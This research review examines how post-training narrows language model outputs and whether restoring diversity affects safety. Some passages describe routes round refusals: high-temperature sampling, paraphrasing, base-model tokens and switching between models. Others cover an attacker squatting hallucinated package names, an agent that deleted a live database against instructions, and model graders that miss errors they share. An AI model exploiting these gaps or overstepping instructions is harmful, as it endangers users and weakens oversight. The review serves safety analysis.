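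A narrow model can raise a population's diversity when few people use it and lower it once most people do. The first few users add something new to the collection, but as adoption spreads, most of the work comes from the model's narrow range. An experiment at a single level of adoption would miss this reversal.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with much newer models than the earlier studies. Participants proposed scientific hypotheses or wrote very short stories, either alone or with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The researchers then mixed the results to simulate different levels of adoption. When the model drafted or finished the work, quality generally rose and diversity fell as adoption increased. Diversity fell most steeply with the model's unedited answers, which the researchers used to represent users who copy everything.

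But when the model only suggested ideas and people did the writing, groups in which everyone used the model produced more varied hypotheses than people working alone, and only slightly less varied stories. How people use a model can therefore affect the diversity of their work more than the model's own low diversity does.

The same study offers the most direct evidence that a model's own output diversity affects its users. The researchers predicted the diversity of work from groups they had left out of their calculations. Their average error was 0.031 when they used only the adoption rate and the diversity of unassisted work. Adding the diversity of the model's own answers and their distance from human answers reduced the error to 0.022, and adding an estimate of the model's influence on the finished work reduced it to 0.016. The predictions were limited to two kinds of short task, and participants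 did not choose whether to use AI.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, added one person to a chain of AI agents that planned, wrote, reviewed and revised a story. Across 427 stories, all-AI chains produced more creative but less diverse stories than all-human chains. A human planner increased diversity without reducing creativity, and the increase persisted through the later AI stages. A human reviser also increased diversity but made the stories less creative, while a human writer or reviewer had much less effect on diversity. Each condition had fewer than 25 complete chains, so the ranking of the four roles is less certain than the difference between all-AI and all-human chains.

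### Similar text and similar beliefs

People who write similar essays with AI may still hold different views on the topic. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, the similarity between essays came from text the model supplied, and the writers' own phrasing did not change. If AI affected only the text, the similarity should disappear when people stop using it. De Rooij and Biskjaer report signs that it persists into later tasks, but only a few studies have tested this.

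*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied how opinions changed when people debated a topic with a chatbot over several turns. Their opinions moved 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than those of people who only read fixed statements, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chatbot's stated position moved 1.2 points toward the user's. A model that shifts toward each user's view offers some protection against convergence, because it does not push everyone toward the same view. However, it would also agree with users who hold false beliefs, so it offers little protection against error.

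*DeliberationBench* (2026) found larger changes. After participants talked with one of six models, their answers changed by an average of 0.94 or 1.30 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on the set of questions. Some of that change may have occurred simply because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The six models had similar effects, so using a different company's model might not lead people to different views.

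However, beliefs can change without becoming more uniform. If everyone moves one point in the same direction, the group is as divided as before. In the same experiment, the gap between political parties barely changed (+0.03 points), but it shrank by 0.31 points in earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed the questions with one another.

#### Does reasoning converge?

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue more broadly that shared models standardize people's language, perspectives and reasoning, and that this reduces groups' ability to solve problems. The article is an opinion piece that draws on other research, and some of its claims are better supported than others.

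- **Language:** When models polished existing texts, the results became more alike and revealed less about their authors' age, politics or personality. This shows what models do to text, and the authors did not have to change how they write.
- **Perspective:** People who wrote with a model that researchers had set up to favour or oppose social media shifted their own opinions in a later survey. This is an experiment on beliefs, but with a deliberately biased model.
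- **Reasoning:** The closest evidence from people is that users of ChatGPT produced more similar ideas. Much of the rest concerns models, such as their unusually uniform answers on tasks where people's guesses vary.

The claim about reasoning is the weakest of the three, because similar ideas can come from different lines of thought and the cited experiments do not show that people's methods of reasoning converge. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has followed users long enough to detect lasting changes in how they reason. They also accept that variety has drawbacks, because people who share a vocabulary and a method find it easier to work together.

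### The lock-in hypothesis

The experiments so far measure a model's effect on people, but developers also train models on what people write and prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback loop could eventually leave a population with false beliefs that contrary evidence would hardly change.

The cause is double counting. Suppose a user starts undecided about a claim and finds evidence that makes it 60 percent likely, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The model learns this belief from the user and repeats it. If the user takes the answer as independent confirmation, the odds become 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, and confidence rises to 69 percent. If the model then repeats this updated belief and the user counts it again, confidence rises to 84 percent without any new evidence.

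Qiu and colleagues analyse a group of N agents, made up of one model and N − 1 users who communicate only through it. The model gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group almost surely fails to reach the truth if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. At or below the threshold, new observations eventually correct the group.

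If the weights stay the same as the group grows, the condition looks easy to meet with millions of users. But if the model gives each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), as it would when averaging their beliefs, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. Their theorem doesn't require post-training to have narrowed the model's outputs. Feedback and misplaced trust are enough, although a model that gives everyone the same answer fits the theorem's assumption of a single broadcast belief.

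They also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read all their opinions. On four contested topics, the agents converged near one end of the range of views. The result is weak evidence about people. GPT-4.1 Nano played both the agents and the authority, so its narrowness may have caused some of the agreement. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people change their beliefs less than language models do, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between eight models and people about which arguments change minds.

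The third test used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with OpenAI's models. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. That variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also looked for sudden bends in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. An analysis of the most active individual users gave results in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

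The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The questions people ask a chatbot are also a distant proxy for their beliefs. A user may raise fewer political topics without adopting anyone else's opinion on them.

### A safety problem or another kind of harm?

Homogenization is a safety concern if it removes independent checks on error. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) summarizes the relevant research on people: pooling judgments helps when errors are independent, but social influence can make people err together. If n people make equally large errors on average, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is only as reliable as that of

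n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. A hundred people with uncorrelated errors count as 100. With a correlation of 0.1 they count as about nine, and however many more people join, the number never exceeds ten.

Using a good model can therefore make each person more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Suppose a model cuts the variance of each person's error from 1 to 0.25 but creates a correlation of 0.3 between people's errors. If 100 unaided people made independent errors, the variance of their average would be 0.01. With the model it would be 0.077, nearly eight times as high. But people share sources and prejudices even without AI. If their errors already had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the unaided group's average would be 0.109, and using the model would lower it.

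Shared mistakes are also harder to notice and correct, because a reviewer who consults the same model as the author is likely to miss the same error. The problem would be most serious if people who supervise AI systems relied on one model to judge another that makes the same mistakes.

One reason to call homogenization a cultural or economic harm rather than a safety cost is that most experiments on group diversity used stories, essays and creative ideas, which can be dull or derivative but are seldom dangerous. Doshi and Hauser's social dilemma is about the supply of novel fiction. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, which they wrote for managers with other co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the same trade-off as a business problem. An article from USC Dornsife, the college where Sourati and colleagues work, emphasizes the loss of traditions and ways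 of communicating. People can value these things highly without thinking that losing them makes an AI system unsafe.

Present evidence fits the cultural and economic description better than the safety one. The safety argument depends on how correlated people's errors are, and none of these experiments on writing and ideas measured that. Researchers could do so by giving groups factual or technical problems, with and without a shared model, and checking how often members make the same mistake and whether anyone catches it.

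## Observations of deployed systems and published text

Researchers have measured how often different language models make the same mistakes, compared the answers that different companies' models give to real users' requests, and searched published writing for signs of AI use. These studies rarely include a base model, so they show how similar deployed systems are but not how much post-training contributed to that similarity.

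### Similar answers from different companies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gathered 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4, such as requests for a motto or a product description. Their main results cover 25 models, which each answered 100 of the requests 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers scored the similarity of each pair of answers, from near 0 for unrelated text to near 1 for nearly identical text.

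When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Switching to another model added little variety, because answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to describe a collection of iPhone cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos.

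These scores are much higher than those for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to this comparison because any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and a format. They looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang's tests, 61 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8. The models therefore repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

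Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the answers used a river. People's answers might be just as narrow, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so a fair test needs a sample of human answers. The researchers tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

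Jiang and colleagues found some support for the mathematical account of narrowing, in which reward models rank acceptable answers against one another. They had 25 people rate each answer, and reward models matched those ratings less closely when people considered the answers about equally good. Part of this drop is automatic, because correlations weaken when answers differ less in quality.

### Less varied information than a web search

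Users word their questions in many ways, which could bring out variety that repeated sampling from one prompt misses. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 prompt wordings. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million factual claims, grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the effective number of different claims about each topic.

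GPT-5 was the most varied model, with an average of 2,621 effective claims per topic. The top Google results for each topic (up to 40) contained an average of 3,110, so GPT-5 was 15.7 percent less varied than search. (A University of Copenhagen press release mistakenly gives this figure as 18.7 percent, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5.) The true gap is probably larger, because the web sample covered its range of claims less completely than the models' samples did.

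Newer versions gave more varied information than older ones in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Giving models search results also increased variety substantially. However, larger models gave less varied information than smaller ones. The researchers suspect this is because larger models memorize more.

Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, so a model that invents facts could score higher than an accurate one. This might explain some of the smaller models' advantage. The web results also came from many authors, and someone who reads only the first page would see far fewer claims than all 40 pages contain.

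The source of the knowledge a model reproduces matters, as well as the amount. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about national topics reflected English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia, and no country showed the reverse. All the prompts were in English, so prompts in the local language might have given a different result. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) likewise reports that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a small standard selection.

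### AI-favoured words in the news

If people publish text written by models, or adopt models' word choices, the words that models use unusually often should become more common. Earlier research found sharp increases in the use of words such as "delve" in English scientific papers. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) looked for the same pattern in news writing.

Juzek had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, complete up to 100,000 half-finished news sentences in each of 34 languages and compared the results with the original endings. In English, "emphasize" appeared near the start of 5,180 of the model's completions and 16 of the originals. The model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages.

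Juzek then tracked the 20 most overused words in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their use rose in 26 of the 34 languages, and by an average of 15.1 percent across all 34. Comparison words, which the model and people had used about equally often, became 4.5 percent less common. The results ranged from an 89 percent rise in Romanian to a 33 percent fall in Persian.

The timing and the comparison words make AI a plausible cause, but they do not prove it. The mix of news sites in the collection changed over the years, and Juzek had no information about individual sources to correct for that. Some of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The selection method may also have exaggerated the rise. Juzek chose words that the model used much more often than news writers had in 2020 and 2021, which favours words that happened to be rare in those years and might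 have recovered anyway.

Even if AI caused the increase, the data cannot show how. A model may have written the sentences, an editor may have used a model to polish them, or journalists may have adopted the words after seeing them often. Only the last would be a change in how people themselves write. More frequent use of a few words does not mean that news writing has become less varied overall, and Juzek does not claim that it has.

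### How shared answers produce shared failures

Shared mistakes can be dangerous, though similar wording alone seldom is. Suppose ten advisers each answer 5 percent of questions wrongly. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with the case where they all make the same errors.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong advisers | 0.5 | 0.5 |
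| At least one is wrong | 40% | 5% |
| A majority is wrong | 1 in 360,000 | 5% |
| All ten are wrong | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Each adviser is equally reliable whether the advisers' errors are independent or identical. If the errors are independent, at least one adviser is wrong on 40 percent of questions, but the disagreement is a warning and the majority is almost always right. If the errors are identical, all the advisers give the same wrong answer to one question in 20, so a second opinion does not help.

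Language models' errors are partly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

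Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often on their errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because test writers include tempting wrong options that people with no common training would also choose.

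The same study found two practical consequences. Models gave less accurate models too much credit when grading them, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model ranked highest. If the firms had picked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent received none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

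Shared errors also limit how much voting between models can help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. A majority of 15 models with independent errors would be right about 98 percent of the time even if each were right only 75 percent of the time. On average, 87 percent of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

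These observations don't show that post-training causes shared errors. Companies train on much of the same web text, so their base models might already make the same mistakes.

### Passwords and package names that attackers can predict

Predictable output can be a security flaw. A password protects an account only if nobody can guess it, but language models favour likely text. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, received the same password request in 50 separate conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times.

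The models' passwords looked strong, mixing letters, digits and symbols, and common strength checkers rated one of them excellent. A random 16-character password has about 98 bits of entropy, but Irregular estimated 27 bits for Claude's. For a 20-character password from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it estimated about 20 bits instead of 120. Twenty bits corresponds to roughly a million equally likely possibilities. Even these estimates may be too high. Claude's figure adds up the entropy of each character separately, although knowing the first characters makes the later ones easier to predict. Average entropy also doesn't show how often the most common password appeared, and a single guess would have matched 36 percent of Claude's passwords.

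Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the highest that Claude allows, made no clear difference. An ordinary random number generator fixes the problem, and coding agents can already run one. However, Irregular found that agents sometimes wrote the password themselves, and that asking them to "suggest" rather than "generate" a password could be enough to cause this. A search of public code found dozens of examples of text typical of model-written passwords. The developers may not have noticed these passwords, because agents often create them while doing another task.

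Programmers install packages of reusable code by name from public registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register one of these names and publish malicious code under it. The attack works only if the name recurs, because an attacker cannot prepare for a name that a model invents only once.

Many of the package names that language models invent recur. Socket, a software security company, describes an experiment in which Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each ten more times. 43 percent of the invented names came back in all ten runs. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an earlier test by Bar Lanyado, who published a harmless package under a recurring invented name and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so the number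 of people misled was probably smaller.

Newer models still recommend software packages that don't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected nearly 200,000 answers to programming questions from five models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package names they mentioned did not exist, and 104 of the invented names appeared in answers from all five models. An attacker who published a malicious package under one of those names could therefore reach users of several companies' models.

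Attacks seem rare so far. About 1 percent of the invented names were registered within six months. Churilov confirmed malware in one of these new packages but did not inspect most of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, but names on it were registered no more often than other names. The comparison was too small to detect anything but a large increase.

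Predictability also helps defenders, who can block a name only if they know it in advance. When Churilov sent an earlier list to the security team of PyPI, the main registry for Python, the team replied that its existing rules left only 41 of the more than 100 Python names open to registration.

Reducing variety can also make this kind of error less frequent. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the share of invented package names, averaged over eight models, fell from 24.7 percent with ordinary sampling to 19.3 percent with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives fewer users an invented name, but each remaining error recurs whenever someone enters the same prompt, which makes it more useful to an attacker. For passwords, less variety is worse, with no such trade-off. At a temperature of zero, Claude returned the same password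 all ten times.

### Where consistency helps

Although passwords should vary, a company wants the same written password policy to produce the same computer settings every time. Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025), in *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, call consistency "paramount" when models write such settings.

It matters even more for agents, which act as well as answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear power, where regulators expect critical systems to respond the same way every time. They ran 15 models repeatedly on two sets of agent tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is

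(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues also compared the actions an agent took in different runs, because two runs can reach the same result in different ways. When an agent's actions vary between runs, it is harder to check that it followed the rules, because the runs an auditor inspects may not resemble the rest. They accept that this kind of consistency may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

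Researchers found that two years of model releases had greatly improved accuracy but only slightly improved overall reliability, and they single out consistency as an urgent research problem. This fits the earlier findings on erratic errors in long reasoning.

Inconsistent behaviour also makes accidents hard to investigate. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If a failure like this occurred in one run in 200, investigators would need about 600 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again.

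Investigators do not always need a model with low output diversity. A sampler gets its random choices from a number generator, so an operator who records the generator's starting value, the model version and every input can in principle replay a run exactly. Small rounding differences between computations can spoil the replay, but investigators can still see what the agent did from a complete log. These records help to explain an accident, but an auditor who wants to predict what the agent will do next still needs it to behave consistently.

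Uniform refusals have a similar value. If a model always refuses a certain request, a user gains nothing by asking again, and an auditor can check the rule with a few tests. In the tests of harmful requests described earlier, models often refused inconsistently, especially when users reworded the request. Uniformity in one product also doesn't extend to others. On Churilov's programming questions, which were the same for every model, the share of answers that were refusals or contained no usable code ranged from 1.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.5 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, which ran with minimal reasoning. If refusals of harmful requests vary as much between companies, someone whom one model consistently refuses can try another.

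## Experiments that restore diversity and check safety

If reduced output diversity itself makes models safe, restoring diversity should make them less safe. Several research groups have restored diversity by changing how they sample from a model, prompt it or train it. Only some of them checked safety, and they usually measured diversity on harmless prompts and safety on harmful ones. Good results on both show that a model can write varied stories and still refuse to help with a weapon, but they don't show what would happen if its answers to harmful requests also became more varied.

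### Raising the temperature

Sampling at a high temperature adds variety to every answer, including refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. They noted which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperature 2. On average, 91.9 percent of the sampled answers to the refused prompts were still refusals. But for 14.5 to 38.2 percent of those prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten samples was a coherent answer that did not refuse.

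This is what supporters of narrowing would predict, but the remedy made only the refusals uniform. The model starts an answer with greedy decoding, and if the opening matches a known refusal phrase, it completes and returns that refusal. Otherwise the software discards the attempt and samples at the high temperature as usual. With this gate, the model kept 98.3 percent of its refusals, and at least 98.1 percent of the prompts it would not refuse still got high-temperature sampling. The median delay for those prompts grew by 2 to 4 percent.

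The gate copies the model's greedy decision, so it also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests. If the model answers a harmful request under greedy decoding, the gate does not block it, and paraphrasing a refused request may be enough to get such an answer.

### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, which is one particular joke when the prompt asks for a single joke, but a varied list that roughly follows what the model learned before post-training when it asks for several with probabilities. Users can get more variety by asking only for answers below a certain probability.

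In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The gains were larger for more capable models.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports part of the explanation. When the researchers asked models for a choice that should have been uniformly random, more than 94 percent of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the models favoured one option by over 14 nats, which is equivalent to odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would only reduce those odds to about 1,100 to one.

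Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a plain request for a list of all the answers with one that also asked for probabilities. With up to 50 answers per question, GPT-4o scored 89.8 percent on coverage with the plain request and 84.3 percent when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 88.6 percent with the plain request and 89.8 percent when also asked for probabilities.

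Zhang and colleagues tested safety separately and report no loss. Their result also weakens the argument that narrow output keeps a model safe. Prompting does not change a model's weights, so the missing answers were still in the aligned model, and a user could recover many of them with a single sentence. If the model stayed safe, something other than narrow output kept it safe, most likely its tendency to refuse.

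### Rewarding variety separately

Slocum and colleagues, who blame the KL penalty for narrowing, propose Soft Preference Learning, which sets the weights of variety and closeness to the reference model separately:

J = average reward + α · H(p) − β · H(p, p₀)

H(p) is the entropy of the trained model's answers. H(p, p₀), the cross-entropy, measures how improbable those answers are under the reference model. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty. When α is larger than β, the optimum is the ordinary one with its probabilities raised to the power β/α and rescaled. The ratio α/β therefore works like a temperature for whole answers. It flattens the distribution over complete answers and keeps their ranking, unlike ordinary temperature, which flattens each choice of token.

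Slocum and colleagues tested the method on versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. A ratio of 1.1 raised the share of the hardest GSM8K arithmetic problems solved within 128 attempts from 48.8 to 58.3 percent, but lowered the share of medium problems solved from 85.3 to 81.1 percent. The models' confidence also matched their accuracy better.

They did not test refusals or harmful answers. One of their quality measures was the average score from a reward model trained on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, but an average is a poor measure of rare harm.

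The formula gives a reason to run such a test. The table applies it to the earlier worked example, with β set to 0.05. The harmful output starts with a probability of 1 percent, and its reward is 1.0 lower than that of the alternatives, which the calculation treats as a single answer.

| α/β | Split between two good answers | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 92/8 | 2 in 100 billion |
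| 1.2 | 88/12 | about 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 77/23 | about 5 in a million |

A ratio of 2 restores some harmless variety but makes the harmful output more than 200,000 times as common. The harmful output is still rare only because the reward gap is wide. Soft Preference Learning flattens differences in reward regardless of what the answers contain, so it is the clearest case in which theory predicts a safety cost.

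### Borrowing variety from the base model

Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, add variety through the training data. Their method, REDIPO, has five steps:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the base model and 16 from its aligned version.
2. Have the aligned model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style without changing their substance.
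3. Remove answers that a judge model considers unsafe, and those that a reward model scores well below the aligned model's average.
4. Pair answers with similar reward scores, and mark the one less like the other candidates as preferred.
5. Train the aligned model on these pairs with DPO.

Because the two answers in a pair are about equally good, training mostly teaches the model to prefer the less common one. The table shows how many of ten answers were distinct and how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

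| Model | Distinct answers: base, aligned, REDIPO | Harmful compliance: base, aligned, REDIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8, 2.6, 6.0 | 41.3%, 4.2%, 2.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2, 5.6, 7.4 | 55.4%, 10.4%, 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8, 5.2, 7.4 | 52.5%, 22.5%, 19.2% |

When asked to name a combat sport, the aligned Llama model answered boxing eight times out of ten. After REDIPO, it named five different sports.

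All three models' outputs became more varied, and no model became measurably less safe. The small drops in harmful compliance are within the margin of error. Qwen's drop was about three requests out of 240.

The safety test has a serious flaw for this purpose, because Samuel and colleagues measured diversity by sampling at a temperature of 1 but measured harmful compliance with one greedy answer per request. Greedy decoding removes the variety that REDIPO added. Angell and colleagues found that a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still answer many of the same requests harmfully when sampled thousands of times. REDIPO might have left these rare harmful answers as rare as before or made them much more common.

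It is also unclear how much of the safety came from filtering. The judge removed only 1 to 2 percent of the candidate answers, but Samuel and colleagues never trained a model without that step. They also discarded any saved version of a model whose safety score had fallen too far. The training prompts were ordinary questions, brainstorming and creative writing, so training was unlikely to disturb refusals anyway.

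Two comparisons from the same experiments suggest that diversity and safety can change independently:

- Ordinary DPO, which preferred whichever answer scored higher, made Llama less diverse and less safe. Distinct answers fell from 5.2 to 3.7, and harmful compliance rose from 22.5 to 36.7 percent.
- An earlier method, DDPO, trains on human-written stories and gives the unusual ones more weight. It made Qwen more diverse than REDIPO did on the same prompts (6.8 distinct answers against 5.9), but harmful compliance reached 29.6 percent, compared with 7.5 for REDIPO.

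The DDPO result may not show that variety is dangerous, because training on human stories seems to have undone much of the model's post-training, including its refusals. The same model also became much worse at following instructions, with its score on one test falling from 82 to 57 percent.

#### Switching between two models

Another method uses the base model during generation. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple rule to choose whether the base model or the aligned model supplies the next token. One version uses the base model when its most likely token has a probability below a threshold, since many continuations are then plausible. It uses the aligned model for punctuation and for words such as "and" or "if", which hold the text together. Raising the threshold means the base model writes more of the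 text.

The method, called BACo, improved a combined measure of diversity and quality by 21.3 percent over the best competing methods that need no training. The two Llama 3 8B models show why a compromise is needed. The base model gave 8.1 distinct answers out of ten with an average quality score of 1.3, while the aligned model gave 2.6 with a score of 7.6.

The main evaluation used 11 measures of diversity and two of quality, but none of harm. Wang and colleagues warn that methods that retrain a model can damage its safety, but their own method uses a base model with no safety training for some of the writing. Research that Howard and colleagues cite found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If the base model wrote those tokens, a refusal might never begin. Checking whether to refuse a request before generating an answer could prevent this, and would be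 easy to test.

### Variety that an operator can switch off

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, which trains a model to vary its answers only on request. During training, the system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles (e.g. "You are role 3"), and the model answers each question once in every role. An answer earns a larger diversity reward the further its meaning is from the most similar of the other five. Only answers whose quality passes a threshold, based on the original model's answers to the same question, get this reward. Without the threshold, the model could earn the reward with irrelevant or malformed text. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages.

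Training Qwen3 8B with MoDA raised the average difference in meaning between its responses by 155 percent on four open-ended tests. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training. Its average score on seven tests of general ability also rose by 10.3 percentage points.

An operator can include a role for brainstorming and omit it for factual questions that need a single standard answer. This is closer to what a developer needs than a model whose answers always vary. But both modes share the same weights, so training could have changed refusals in either. The 11 tests cover mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness, instructions, scientific ideas and creative writing, but not refusals. The quality threshold would protect safety only if the reward model scored harmful answers below it.

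### Is the safest method the least diverse?

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared six methods on LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. They started with supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. They then trained this model further on preferences that covered both instructions and safety, using each of four methods: DPO, PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF), KTO (which needs only a good or bad label for each answer) and ORPO (which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term and uses no reference model).

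The sixth method, best-of-N, drew 16 answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The table shows results at a temperature of 1, averaging diversity of meaning over four sets of harmless prompts and harmful compliance over three sets of harmful ones. The paper gives no separate diversity measurements for best-of-N.

| Method | Diversity of meaning | Harmful requests answered |
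|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.28 | 56% |
| ORPO | 0.29 | 32% |
| KTO | 0.24 | 22% |
| PPO | 0.28 | 8% |
| DPO | 0.26 | 5% |

KTO had the least varied outputs but was not the safest method, since it answered more than four times as many harmful requests as DPO. PPO was about as varied as supervised fine-tuning and answered a seventh as many harmful requests. However, PPO refused 5 percent of one set of harmless requests, while the other methods refused 1 to 2 percent.

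The comparison is somewhat unfair to supervised fine-tuning because only the later methods used safety data, but this difference makes it informative about narrowing. Adding safety preferences removed most of the harmful answers and hardly changed the variety of harmless ones. The formula for the optimum predicts this result when the reward gap is large between harmful and harmless answers but small among harmless ones.

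In a second test, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 roughly tripled a combined diversity score on prompts like those in training. No method lost more than two percentage points of safety on any of the harmful sets, and best-of-N became safer, probably because more varied candidates were more likely to include a refusal for the reward model to select. Howard and colleagues' results suggest that safety declines at higher temperatures.

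No training method was best at everything. Models trained with DPO and KTO stayed the most factual on unfamiliar prompts. DPO models were also the most likely to offer a safe alternative when they refused, but their responses were very long. PPO gave the best compromise between brevity and useful refusals.

The ranking may not carry over to other models. The Qwen2 model trained with KTO answered 16 to 17 percent of the harmful requests in the two unfamiliar sets, while the one trained with DPO answered about 42 percent. The differences in diversity are small. Every model in the comparison had also already been through supervised fine-tuning, which caused the largest single loss of diversity in Olmo 3.

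#### When raters disagree about harm

Developers partly choose what counts as safe when they choose who rates a model's responses. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' preferences behaved differently.

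In one study, training that preserved disagreement between raters reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on the majority's judgment. One likely reason is that a majority vote discards a minority's warning that an answer is offensive. The study did not test whether the models help with dangerous acts, where a developer would probably defer to experts. Preserving disagreement in the training data also doesn't guarantee more varied answers.

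### Keeping variety where it is wanted

Whether two answers count as different depends on the task. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent*, divide tasks into eight categories, each with its own definition of variety. Solutions to a mathematics problem may use different methods but should reach the same final answer, while stories should differ in plot or setting, not just vocabulary. When they prompted models for the kind of variety that suited each category, diversity increased where it was wanted and answers stayed consistent elsewhere, with no loss of quality.

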